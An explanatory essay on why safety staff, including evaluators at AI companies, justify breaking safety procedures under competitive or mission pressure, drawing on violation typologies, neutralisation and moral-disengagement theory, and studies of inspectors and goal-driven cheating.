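# Why safety staff justify breaking safety procedures for competition or a mission

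## What is a breach of a safety procedure, and who are safety staff?

A safety procedure is a written rule or required step meant to prevent harm. A nuclear plant has procedures for testing its reactor, an airline has them for signing off repairs, and a company that builds advanced AI has a list of tests that a new model must go through before the public can use it. Organisations that do dangerous work employ safety staff to make sure that everyone follows these procedures. Sometimes safety staff break a procedure themselves, or let a colleague break it, and justify it by saying that something larger was at stake, for example that a rival was about to pull ahead or that the public badly needed what the organisation was making.

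The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 first led the British psychologist James Reason to study deliberate rule-breaking. His *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008) recounts how the operators shut down one safety system after another to finish testing an electrical device. The device was itself a safety measure, meant to power the emergency cooling pumps for the two or three minutes between a loss of outside power and the diesel generators taking over. *Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016) counts seven human actions that led directly to the accident, five of which were deliberate departures from written rules and instructions. Reason does not blame the operators for all of this, because the test plan itself called for disconnecting the emergency core cooling system.

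### What a safety framework contains

AI companies publish their main safety procedures in a safety framework, a policy that sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts eleven more companies that have followed. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the frameworks usually include tests for severe risks, information security, safeguards on release and some means of holding the company to account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The policy's safeguards against this include filters on dangerous requests and rules about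 which trusted users may bypass them. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" have to approve. Staff can report noncompliance anonymously, and about once a year an outside party checks whether the company kept to its main procedures. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a High and a Critical threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*. It will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and it requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before employees can use it for practical work, and another before it goes to outsiders.

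Only the binding lines in such a document are procedures that a company can breach. Anthropic describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments, and says outright that it cannot commit on its own to its recommendations for the whole industry. A company that falls short of such a goal or recommendation may have let people down, but it has not committed a breach.

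### An invented case: ten days of testing, four days to launch

In an invented case, an evaluator at an AI company tests new models for dangerous abilities. The company's safety framework requires a ten-day test before any release, but the launch is in four days. A rival is launching a comparable model the same week.

On launch day the test is unfinished and the model goes out. Whether that was a breach depends on how it came about.

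If the evaluator misread the framework and thought a shorter test applied, she made an error. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines an error as an action or decision that the person did not intend, and a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure. If she knew about the ten-day requirement, stopped after four days and signed the form anyway, she committed a breach, which is a deliberate departure from a safety procedure that was still in force. She need not have wanted any harm, and people who break safety rules rarely do.

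She might have had a waiver, which is an exception that someone with the authority to grant it has approved and recorded in advance. Informal approval from the head of product is not a waiver, because rank in the company does not by itself give someone authority under the procedure. A memo written the following week is not a waiver either, because the exception must be recorded beforehand.

Or the company might have changed the rule to four days. Anthropic's policy provides an example of how to do this openly. The board approves the change, and the company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect, with a log of the differences. The log listed nine versions by July 2026, five of them from that year. The third major version, of February 2026, dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to bring its own risks down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic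 justified this with an argument about competition, that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The evaluator might reason in much the same way on day four, but she would be deciding alone, and nobody outside would know. GovAI thinks it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. That seems right, but an open change can still be a bad decision even though it is not a breach. It can also lower the standard for every future model, while a breach lowers it for one.

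Some rules also allow exceptions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another provider releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise. A company that uses such a clause as written is following its framework, but a rival's launch date alone would not meet the conditions.

The distinction between error and breach matters in practice because the two have different causes. *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* reports that violations are linked more to attitudes and social pressures, and errors more to limits on how well people process information. They also seem to differ in how dangerous they are. In a survey of 1,656 drivers described by Hudson and colleagues, the violations drivers admitted to predicted their accidents, but their errors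 and lapses did not. The data are self-reported and about driving, so they should not carry too much weight, but there is a plausible mechanism. A breach removes one layer of protection, which leaves less to catch an ordinary mistake by someone else, and the person who commits it almost always assumes that everyone else will do their part correctly. The evaluator who skips six days of testing is relying on a colleague to have set up the model's filters properly.

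### Reason's types of violation

Accident researchers mostly call a breach a "violation". Hudson and colleagues also list an "unintentional violation", when someone does not know or understand the rule, but under HSE's definition that is an error. James Reason sorts violations by their causes.

A routine violation is a habitual shortcut, taken where the official procedure is clumsy and few people object to breaking it. Reason gives the example of a city park where people leave the architect's paths and wear muddy tracks across the grass between the bus stop and the underground station. Hudson and colleagues add that a work group can come to accept such a shortcut as the normal way of doing the job. On a larger scale, this merges into normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from procedure comes to seem normal because no disaster has followed.

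Optimising violations serve a personal goal that has little to do with the task. For example, a driver who needs to get from A to B might speed because they enjoy going fast.

A situational violation, which Reason also calls a necessary one, happens when the rules do not fit the job. British Rail forbade its shunters, the workers who couple wagons, to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But some couplings were too short to connect except at the moment of contact, when the buffers compressed. To couple those wagons, shunters had to stand in the gap, and shunters died every year between the buffers. Reason's general explanation is that each accident adds a new prohibition to the rule book, so the range of permitted actions shrinks as a technology matures, while the range of actions the work requires may not.

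Exceptional violations happen in rare circumstances, often emergencies. For example, two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one climbs into a pit and collapses from poisonous fumes. The other has been trained to radio for help and stay out, but jumps in after him. This has happened more than once, with fatal results.

*Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, applied these types to 31 violations that pharmacists and their support staff described. Fourteen were routine, eight situational, five exceptional and four optimising. One routine violation was dispensing medicine from prescriptions that local doctors had not signed. The sample is small and depends on what people were willing to admit, but it suggests that dramatic cases are a minority.

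None of this quite fits a person who breaks a rule for the organisation's sake. Reason ties routine and optimising violations to personal goals, and situational ones to defects in the workplace. The Energy Institute's *Human error and non-compliance* (2011), a briefing note for industry, has a longer list with a separate entry for "organisational benefit", meaning violations for the real or assumed good of the employer. "Assumed" is an important word there, since nobody at the top need have asked for anything. (*The Impact of Coworkers’ Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, a study of construction crews, puts getting the job done on time for the organisation under routine violations, so the sorting is not settled.)

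If the invented evaluator stops on day four to keep her company level with its rival, her breach belongs under organisational benefit. She might well prefer to call it situational, and Hudson and colleagues do count time pressure among the causes of situational violations. But the shunter could not couple those wagons at all under the rules, whereas the evaluator can do her job under them if she takes ten days and the company misses its launch date. She can say the rules made her job impossible only if she has quietly redefined the job to include meeting that date.

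The subject is also difficult because people judge violations by how they turn out. Hudson and colleagues observe that a successful violation may be seen as initiative. Some deviations are warranted, but only because they meet stated conditions, such as an immediate danger, and are open to later review, regardless of whether they succeed.

### Who safety staff are, and who pays them

Safety staff are people with a formal duty to test, inspect, certify or monitor for safety. They include evaluators who test AI models for dangerous abilities, plant inspectors, and quality engineers who can reject a part. Some are employed by a company but act for the government. In the United States, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration delegates part of its certification work to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

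Most safety staff are paid by the organisation they check. This has advantages, because insiders know the product and can get at the data. But when safety staff need to delay a launch, their salaries, promotions and usually some of their friendships depend on people who want it to go ahead. This puts pressure on them even if nobody threatens them. At a company with a mission, they may also share the mission and want the launch as much as the sales team does.

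Anthropic's own policy indicates how serious the conflict is. It requires that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone who works there. It also excludes teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. These are sensible conditions for an independent evaluator (a person or body outside the developer that tests its systems or examines its practices), but no employee could meet them. The policy makes some allowance for this within the company. Staff can raise noncompliance with an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

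### Committing, approving, objecting

"The safety team let it through" can describe different situations. In the invented case, the evaluator may commit the breach herself by cutting the test short. Or a junior colleague may cut it short, and she approves the breach by signing a result she knows is incomplete. Or she may object in writing, but management overrules her and launches.

Only someone who commits or approves a breach can be rationalising a breach of their own. An evaluator who objected and was overruled has no such breach to rationalise, so it is unfair to group her with the people who overruled her. But if she later signs a form that records the test as complete, she has committed a breach despite her earlier objection.

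A company can reject its safety staff's advice without breaching a safety procedure. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Rejecting a recommendation may be a bad decision, but a breach would mean skipping a step that the framework requires.

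It is hard to tell beforehand who will object to breaking a procedure. Hudson and colleagues report a survey of offshore oil and gas workers in which 33.8 per cent had not recently broken rules but would have had no great problem doing so. Only 22.5 per cent had not recently broken rules and were not inclined to. The respondents were not specifically safety staff, who may be more careful to begin with. Still, a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks if the person has never faced a pressing deadline, such as a launch four days away.

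### Rationalisation, and a test for it

A rationalisation is a reason someone adopts because it permits what they already want to do. People often believe their rationalisations sincerely, so asking them whether they mean it does not help much.

A more useful test is whether safety staff would accept the same reason from a rival. Suppose the evaluator's counterpart at the other company also stops a ten-day test on day four. He explains that a competitor is launching this week, and that the world will be safer if the more careful company stays in front. If the evaluator finds this reckless coming from him, the reason is probably not what persuades her in her own case.

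She could reply that the cases differ because her company really is more careful than his. That may be true, but he believes the same about his company. Her reply only counts if it is based on a difference that someone outside both companies could check, for example that her model has working filters against dangerous requests and his has none.

The test detects only double standards, so an evaluator who would let every company skip its tests passes it despite having a terrible reason. Failing it does not prove that the breach was wrong, since a person may act for a bad reason when a good one exists. The test also applies to people who have broken no rule. A manager with full authority to grant a waiver may record it properly and in advance, but still grant it because she wants to launch on Friday.

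## What reasons do people give themselves for breaking a safety rule?

People who break a safety rule often still believe in it. The evaluator in the invented case might defend the ten-day test and be appalled if an airline skipped a step in its engine checks, yet still stop her own test on day four. Sociologists use the term "neutralisation" for a justification that lets people break a rule they still accept in general.

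The idea comes from research on teenage delinquents. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) argued that delinquents mostly accept society's rules but give themselves extra exceptions. Criminal law already has some exceptions, like self-defence and necessity, and delinquents stretch these much further than a court would. If delinquents instead believed crime was right, as others had argued, a boy who got caught should feel indignant or martyred. Yet many seemed ashamed, though Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence for this was clinical or impressionistic. Delinquents also tended to admire honest people, and they had rules about whom not to rob, such as friends.

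### The five techniques

The first technique is denial of responsibility. A delinquent might blame his parents or his neighbourhood until he sees himself as a billiard ball, moved by outside forces. The evaluator could say, "Someone above me picked the launch date, and I only work here." She could also blame the rival, since a company cannot control when its competitors launch.

Denial of injury means telling oneself that nobody really gets hurt. In the original examples, vandalism becomes "mischief" and car theft becomes "borrowing". The evaluator might think, "The last six days of the test have never turned anything up." This may well be true. Many safety tests are meant to catch rare problems, so skipping one usually causes no visible harm.

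Sykes and Matza describe two forms of denial of the victim. In one, the offender thinks the victim deserved it, as when a boy vandalises the property of a teacher who treated him unfairly. The evaluator might say of the rival, "They've cut corners for years, so they can hardly complain if we do it once." The second form fits her better, because her half-tested model mainly puts people other than the rival at risk. In this form, the victim is absent, unknown or only a vague idea, so the offender barely thinks about them. When the model launches, she can't identify the people it might hurt, and it may never hurt anyone.

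People who condemn the condemners shift attention from their own conduct to the motives of those who object. Delinquents said the police were corrupt and teachers had favourites. The evaluator might say that the people who wrote the ten-day rule have never tested a model, or that outside critics would attack the company whatever it did.

The last justification is the appeal to higher loyalties, which Sykes and Matza sum up in the slogan "I didn't do it for myself." The delinquent breaks the law for his friends or his gang. He does not reject the law, but he thinks he has to choose between it and his friends, and that his friends come first. The evaluator might say, "My team has worked nights for a year, and I won't be the one who lets them down."

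Sykes and Matza were interested in what these reasons did for the person who held them, not in whether they were true. Calling a reason a neutralisation therefore doesn't refute it. For example, a staff member who says that a superior chose the launch date may be right.

### Necessity and the ledger

Researchers have since added many more techniques. Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance (2020), in *Can Individuals' Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?*, credit the criminologist William Minor with one of these, the "defense of necessity", the claim that there was no real alternative. The evaluator would say, "We had no choice. They were launching on Thursday." But she could have missed the launch, so by "necessity" she means only that the alternative was very undesirable.

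The "metaphor of the ledger" treats good conduct as credit that a person can draw on later. An evaluator might say, "I've run every test in full for three years, so I've earned one short one." This reason could be especially tempting for safety staff, because someone who has spent years holding up risky releases, and has made enemies by doing it, would have a lot of credit. But her earlier tests were of earlier models and provide no information about what the new model can do.

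### What moral disengagement adds

The psychologist Albert Bandura called his parallel account moral disengagement. He argued that people mostly keep to their moral standards because they would condemn themselves otherwise, but that they can switch off this self-condemnation for particular acts. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes four ways of doing this. People can redescribe the conduct so that it looks acceptable, play down their own part in it, ignore or minimise its consequences, or blame and dehumanise the victims.

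Much of Bandura's account overlaps with the five techniques. He writes about massacres and executions, so applying his account to an unfinished test requires some caution. His biggest additions are in the first group of mechanisms, which contains moral justification, euphemism and advantageous comparison. He considers these three together the most powerful set.

Moral justification presents a harmful act as serving a worthy purpose. It resembles the appeal to higher loyalties but differs in two ways. The first is whom the person thinks they are serving. Sykes and Matza's delinquent puts a small group, his friends, ahead of the wider society. An evaluator who cuts her test short so that a careful company can stay ahead thinks she is serving a group larger than the one that wrote the rule, perhaps everyone alive. The second difference is how the person feels afterwards. Sykes and Matza thought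 a neutralisation made a violation "acceptable" if not "right". Bandura argues that a high moral purpose also brings self-approval, so that people become proud of what they would once have condemned. An evaluator who tells herself that nobody will get hurt may still be uneasy when she signs the form, while one who thinks she is protecting the world may feel that finishing the test would have been selfish.

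Euphemism makes breaking a rule easier to justify by giving the act a harmless name. Bandura's examples include the nuclear industry's "energetic disassembly" for an explosion and "normal aberration" for a reactor accident. He also cites an experiment by Edward Diener and colleagues in which people behaved much more cruelly when their aggression had a sanitised name. The evaluator might write "accelerated evaluation" in her report instead of "we skipped six days of testing".

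Advantageous comparison makes an act look good by putting it next to something worse. The evaluator might say, "Four days isn't ideal, but the other company's model has no filters at all." Bandura explains how people use such comparisons to justify violence by its consequences, and the steps carry over quite well to breaking a safety rule. First they judge that the harmless options would not work. Then they compare the harm they are about to do with what an adversary is doing or might do, and conclude that they will prevent more suffering than they cause. The evaluator would decide that asking for a delay is pointless, and that a rival in the lead would be far worse than a gap in one test.

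Both steps depend on guesses about the future. The size of the threat is supposed to justify the drastic option, but Bandura points out that people who already prefer the drastic option tend to see a bigger threat. Their choice of analogy matters too. In a study by Thomas Gilovich, people favoured more intervention in an international crisis when it was likened to Munich than when it was likened to Vietnam. Someone could liken a race between AI companies to the race for the atomic bomb or to a price war between two airlines, and the analogy might largely determine whether they think a drastic option is justified.

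Bandura adds to denial of responsibility by noting that real managers rarely take responsibility for harm openly, unlike the authority in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. They hint, avoid asking obvious questions and keep themselves uninformed, which protects them if things go wrong. Their best subordinates feel a strong duty to their superiors but no responsibility for the effects of their work. The head of product could get the evaluator to cut the test short just by saying "I'm sure you'll find a way to make Thursday", and each of them could later say that the other had decided.

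### Competition, a mission, and the police

Necessity, denial of responsibility and advantageous comparison fit competition better, because staff can say that a rival forced them to break the rule or that the rival behaves worse than they do. Moral justification and condemning critics for not understanding what is at stake fit a mission better. Denial of injury and the ledger fit either.

People who cite competition are mostly excusing the breach, while people who cite a mission mostly claim that it was right. Suppose a rival postpones its launch by a month. An evaluator who said the race left her no choice but to skip tests no longer has that reason and should go back to testing, but one who believes the world needs the model as soon as possible still has hers. A mission may therefore be the more durable motive, though experiments would have to show whether it makes people break more rules.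 The two motives can also overlap. If a company's mission is to make sure that a careful developer builds the technology first, beating the rival is part of the mission, and staff can use every competitive excuse as a moral justification too.

The best-known case of people breaking rules to protect society comes from policing. The criminologists John Crank and Michael Caldero call it the corruption of noble cause in their book *Police Ethics* (2000). Suppose an officer is certain that a man is a rapist but found the decisive evidence in an illegal search, so he writes in his report that it was in plain view. He gains nothing for himself, and he may think a decent officer would have to do the same. Sykes and Matza had earlier noted the public's fondness for the tough detective who seeks justice outside the law, and they saw him as a descendant of Robin Hood.

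The officer and the evaluator both have the job of protecting people, so they can easily see a procedure as an obstacle to that job, even though the procedure protects people too. Rules on searches and evidence exist partly because officers are sometimes certain that the wrong person is guilty. A test runs for ten days because people can feel confident on day four and be mistaken. Both the officer and the evaluator justify skipping the check by citing the confidence it was meant to test.

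The comparison with policing is imperfect. The officer's lie harms a particular man who can hire a lawyer and contest it, while the people at risk from an untested model usually don't know that anyone skipped the testing. The officer also isn't competing with another police force, so policing can show how a good cause leads people to break procedure, but it is less helpful for understanding competition.

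### How a wanted conclusion comes to feel objective

The evaluator can do all this without knowingly lying to herself. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of research on how people's wishes affect their reasoning, distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with a directional goal try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed.

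The bias enters earlier, when people look for reasons. A student who wants to believe that she will do well remembers more of her successes than her failures, and may invent a theory about why her personality suits academic work. Each reason she finds may be true. But she does not notice that she has searched only part of what she knows, or that she could have justified the opposite conclusion if she had wanted to believe it. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase taken from other researchers.

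The evaluator might go through the same process on day four. She remembers three earlier models whose last six days of testing found nothing. She does not think of the fourth, where a problem appeared on day nine, or she remembers it and decides it was a different kind of model. Then she writes a careful memo. Her expertise may make things worse, because she has more true facts to choose from than a layperson and knows what a good memo looks like. But Kunda's account implies that if the first four days had turned up something alarming, she probably couldn't write a memo that convinced even herself.

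Kunda also cites evidence that time pressure makes several ordinary biases worse, and that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgements to others. In a simulated murder trial run by Philip Tetlock, telling people they would have to justify their judgements reduced the undue weight they gave to the evidence they saw first, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. However, the participants in this research had no reason to prefer one answer, unlike the evaluator.

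In the 1970s, critics argued that researchers could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without any motive, because people draw the conclusions that seem most plausible given what they already believe. The evaluator, for example, may think her company is more careful than its rival because she wants to believe it, or because she has watched her colleagues being careful for three years and has never been inside the rival's building. Kunda responded by looking at which memories and rules people call on when their goals change. But for a single decision by one person, an outsider often can't tell whether a motive shaped the reasoning.

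### What surveys of employees have found

In the most useful survey for this question, *Neutralization* (2010), Siponen and Vance studied why employees deliberately break their employers' information security policies. They first asked 111 security experts and managers in Finnish organisations which violations were most common, and used the 54 replies to write three short stories. In one, a manager called Pekka copies a customer database, including credit card numbers, to an unencrypted USB drive so that he can work on a trip. In the others, Seija leaves her workstation logged in because her manager told her to, and Hannu gives a colleague his password. All three expect to save their company time, so their breaches are meant to benefit the organisation.

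Respondents estimated how likely they were to do what the character did. They also answered questions about punishment and shame, and gave their views on statements expressing six kinds of neutralisation, which did not include denial of the victim. The table gives the correlation of each with the intention to break the policy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Reason or deterrent | Example of what respondents considered | Correlation with intention |
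|---|---|---|
| Higher loyalties | Breaking the policy is all right to get a job done | 0.66 |
| Necessity | It is all right under a tight deadline | 0.57 |
| Ledger | Hard work makes up for an occasional violation | 0.55 |
| Denial of injury | It is OK if no harm is done | 0.53 |
| Condemning the condemners | It is less wrong if the policy takes too much time | 0.45 |
| Denial of responsibility | It is OK if you aren't sure what the policy is | 0.34 |
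| Formal sanctions | How likely and how serious a reprimand would be | −0.28 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 44 per cent for higher loyalties and 8 per cent for formal sanctions. On these figures, the excuses an employee accepts predict their intentions far better than their fear of a reprimand does. Anthony Vance's doctoral dissertation, *Why do employees violate IS security policies?* (2010), broadly fits this. Vance tested neutralisation theory and two other theories in three surveys, with 1,423 professionals from seven organisations in all, and found several factors that strongly predicted intentions to violate policy.

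The statements behind "higher loyalties" in the table are about getting one's work done, although the label suggests devotion to a cause. Siponen and Vance dropped a third statement, about completing a task that management had set, to improve the measure. So the highest figure in the table is evidence about production pressure, and hardly any evidence about missions. The statements for "denial of responsibility" are about not knowing or not understanding the policy. They describe an error rather than a deliberate breach, which may be one reason the figure is low.

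The categories also overlap. Higher loyalties and necessity correlate at 0.77, more strongly than either correlates with intention. Kaptein and van Helvoort (2019), in *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, repeat a warning from earlier reviewers that overlap between the techniques may explain why findings in the field are inconsistent. Concluding that people who accept one excuse tend to accept several is therefore safer than ranking the excuses.

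A more basic worry is that the questions come close to measuring the same thing twice. Someone who agrees that it is all right to break the policy to get a job done will naturally say they might do what Pekka did. Siponen and Vance checked whether using a single questionnaire had inflated their results and concluded that it had not. But these checks only test for bias in the method and cannot show that the excuse and the intention are separate things.

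Auditors are closer to safety staff than office workers are, because they too check an organisation that pays them and can dismiss them. Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021), in *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, note that Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's fraudulent accounts, earned more than half of its $52 million in Enron fees from consulting. They gave future auditors a scenario about altering working papers to hide a security problem, an offence that could end an auditor's career. The threat of punishment mattered a good deal here, reducing participants' intentions to alter the papers. But some of the intention to falsify was still associated with denial of responsibility, such as arguing that a supervisor had applied pressure. That excuse is much closer to the evaluator's "I only work here" than claiming not to have read the policy is.

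### Does the reason come before the breach or after it?

Sykes and Matza argued that offenders often justify an act to themselves before they commit it, and that the justification makes the act possible by keeping guilt from stopping them. People had previously assumed that offenders make up their justifications afterwards to escape blame.

The criminologists Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes disputed this in a 2005 review of five decades of research, asking how anyone could neutralise something they had not done yet. They thought the theory had received only mixed support because researchers had used it to explain why people start offending, and that it better explains why some people carry on and others stop. They also rejected the assumption that every excuse is bad.

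Both sides could be right about the same person at different times. Suppose the evaluator first breaks the rule when she is working late and signs the form almost without thinking. Afterwards, she tells herself that nothing is ever found in the last six days. At the next launch, she already has this reason before she breaks the rule again. If this is how it usually happens, arguing with people's excuses would do little to prevent a first breach but could help prevent a second.

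Surveys like Siponen and Vance's cannot show whether people form the excuse before or after they first break the rule, because the surveys measure the excuse and the intention at the same time. Someone who has shared their password for years will probably both approve of doing it and expect to do it again. *Neutralization* (2021), a handbook chapter, concludes that neutralisations play an important part in decisions to offend, but lists their timing as an open problem.

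Siponen and colleagues ran a quasi-experiment with 80 people at a large multinational company, in which one group received training that countered common excuses for weak passwords. Afterwards, this group was less inclined to use the excuses and more inclined to choose strong passwords, and the difference was still there three weeks later. This is some evidence that excuses help to cause breaches, but it is fairly weak. The study was not fully randomised, the training also covered the rules themselves, and the trained group had just learned which answers the trainers hoped to hear.

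That last problem is serious because the results rest largely on what people said they intended to do, as they do in most of this research. Willison, Warkentin and Johnston (2017), who studied computer abuse by employees, used intentions because they considered actual behaviour impossible to measure in that setting. The direction of the bias is unclear, since people may understate what they would do out of embarrassment, or overstate it because agreeing with a story has no consequences. In either case, they answer without the pressure of a launch deadline or colleagues waiting for them.

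However, employees may not always use these techniques to justify their breaches. *Kriittinen analyysi neutralisoimisteorian soveltamisesta tietojärjestelmätieteessä* (Vestman, 2020), a Finnish dissertation that criticises how security researchers have used the theory, found support for this. Sykes and Matza had allowed for something similar, since they thought some delinquents were so cut off from law-abiding people that they needed no excuses. A milder version of this can happen in an office. If everyone in Seija's department leaves their workstation logged in, she may feel no guilt about doing the same and so need no excuse.

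## Do competition and a good cause make people break more rules?

Surveys about excuses mostly measure what people say they would do. Studies of competition have also recorded what people did, and the largest is about inspectors, whose job resembles that of safety staff. Research on good causes relies on surveys and on experiments that test only a closely related question.

Researchers have found fabricated data in some well-known studies of dishonesty, which is a reason to check for retractions before relying on a finding. The publishers' and universities' pages for the four main studies below had no retraction notice in copies saved between October 2025 and June 2026, though that does not prove the data are sound.

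### Car inspectors with rivals nearby

In New York State, private garages test cars for excess pollution. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less. Most also do repairs, which earn far more than tests, and a driver whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to come back the following year. Illegally passing cars that pollute too much can therefore help a garage keep customers.

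Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, asked whether garages pass more cars when they have more rivals nearby. They used records of 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each garage had an average of 1.6 other garages within 0.2 miles. They compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year.

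Each extra rival was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Since 93 per cent of cars pass anyway, that rise has to come from the 7 per cent that fail. The researchers estimate that one more rival lets through about one in every hundred cars that should fail. The first rival seems to matter about three times as much as the average one. If no garage had had a rival within two blocks, roughly 39,000 more tests would have ended in a fail over the four years.

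The higher pass rates in crowded areas are hard to explain without cheating, though they don't prove it, since garages there might just see cleaner cars. Of the garages, 442 belong to organisations such as police departments, universities and utilities, and test only their own vehicles. They have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more garages nearby.

Each extra rival raised the pass rate of cars from 2000 or earlier by about 0.25 points but had practically no effect on newer cars. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that the test checks. Cheating this way works better on the older cars because the rules allowed them two unset indicators and newer cars only one. Extra rivals also had practically no effect on the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch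 garages.

New garages responded to rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones. They were struggling to survive, as 40 per cent stopped testing within a year. New garages with no rival nearby were slightly stricter than other garages.

Bennett and colleagues say their results are not definitive proof of cause and effect, because nobody assigned rivals to garages at random. Mechanics at nearby garages might also learn tricks from each other, though the researchers think this is unlikely to explain much, since the tricks are easy and mechanics change jobs often.

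The effect of one rival is also small compared with the amount of cheating that happens anyway. Earlier studies of an older exhaust test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. The tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But even a garage with no rival within two blocks has reason to keep its customers happy, because they can drive a little further.

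Almost all the inspectors earn an hourly wage, and undercover operations rarely found them taking bribes, so they gain little directly from passing a dirty car. Yet an inspector who moves to another garage tends to adopt the new garage's pass rate. The pressure to be lenient apparently starts with the business and reaches the inspector through managers and colleagues. The evaluator in the invented case is in much the same position, since she isn't paid per launch either.

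The comparison is also weaker because a garage's customers are buying the test result itself and want a lenient one, while an AI company's customers are buying a model, and few of them are asking for less testing. They want a good model soon, and skipping tests is one way to deliver it faster.

Independent evaluators are a closer match for the garages if they compete for contracts from the developers they assess. A developer that dislikes a harsh report can hire another evaluator next year. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar case in finance, where companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate those bonds, and ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose and paid pollution auditors (see the section on oversight).

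### Can competition reward strictness?

Competition could in principle reduce rule-breaking if customers value a reputation for being strict. In Thanassoulis's (2022) mathematical model of misconduct among competing firms, a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response.

Strictness could be such a niche. Someone buying a used car would want an honest inspection, and might pay extra for one from a garage known for failing cars. Similarly, a hospital choosing an AI model might prefer a company that finishes its tests.

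This only works if the customer wants strictness and can recognise it. The New York drivers didn't want it. The hospital may want it, but it sees only the launch date and the price, and usually can't tell whether a test ran for ten days or four. A company that cuts its tests short therefore looks as careful as one that doesn't, until something goes wrong. If companies published their test results or let an outsider confirm them, the strict ones could more easily get credit for it.

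The model is theoretical, with no data from a real market in which strict firms won customers. The New York figures offer a little indirect, mixed evidence. Among garages with no rival nearby, 10.9 per cent were in the tenth of the state with the lowest pass rates, compared with 9.1 per cent of those with a rival nearby. So competition made very strict garages somewhat rarer but came nowhere near eliminating them. These figures do not adjust for the cars each garage tested, but Bennett and colleagues got nearly the same result when they did.

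### Missing a target by a little

Safety staff often experience competition as a target, such as a launch date. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested whether having a target makes people misreport their results. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make as many words as they could from seven letters. One group only had to do their best. The researchers gave a second group a hard goal of nine words per round, which about the top tenth of an earlier group had reached. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it.

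The students then checked their own words with a Scrabble dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine words. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes. The students didn't know that one extra round had used different letters for each of them, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning anyone's name.

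| Group | Students who overstated at least once | Rounds overstated when exactly one word short |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 15% (4 of 27) |
| Goal of nine words | 22.7% | 34% (10 of 29) |
| Goal of nine words, with $2 for meeting it | 30.2% | 48% (16 of 33) |

Careless counting can't explain this, because careless students would sometimes claim too few words as well. The students with goals overstated their counts significantly more often than they understated them.

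The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was too small to rule out chance, so the money may have added little. The evidence for the unpaid goal alone is also weak. Its difference from "do your best" was barely statistically significant, and only because Schweitzer and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction, instead of the more usual two-sided test. The two goal groups combined differed more clearly from the "do your best" group.

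Closeness to the target had the largest effect on lying. Students who lied about some rounds but not others had made an average of 7.5 words in the rounds they lied about and 5 in the rest. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss is more painful to admit.

The students also seemed to need to lie before they could take the money, even though they paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills and nobody was watching. Many falsely claimed success and kept the $2, but only one took money for a round they admitted failing, and that student took only $1. This fits the idea that people look for a justification before taking money they aren't owed.

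If the same holds for safety testing, the evaluator is more likely to stop the test early on day nine than on day four. After four days she would have to pretend to have done most of the test, but after nine she may feel that it is as good as complete. Similarly, people may be more likely to rerun a test or question its scoring when a model scores just above a risk threshold than when it scores far above it.

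Schweitzer and colleagues emphasise that their students were anonymous, and that goals may not increase cheating much where other people can see the work. An evaluator, by contrast, signs her name. She also has more at stake than a few dollars, which could make her more careful or more tempted. None of the students was competing with anyone, so the experiment is evidence about the deadlines that rivals cause but not about rivalry itself. Even in the paid group, about 70 per cent of students never overstated.

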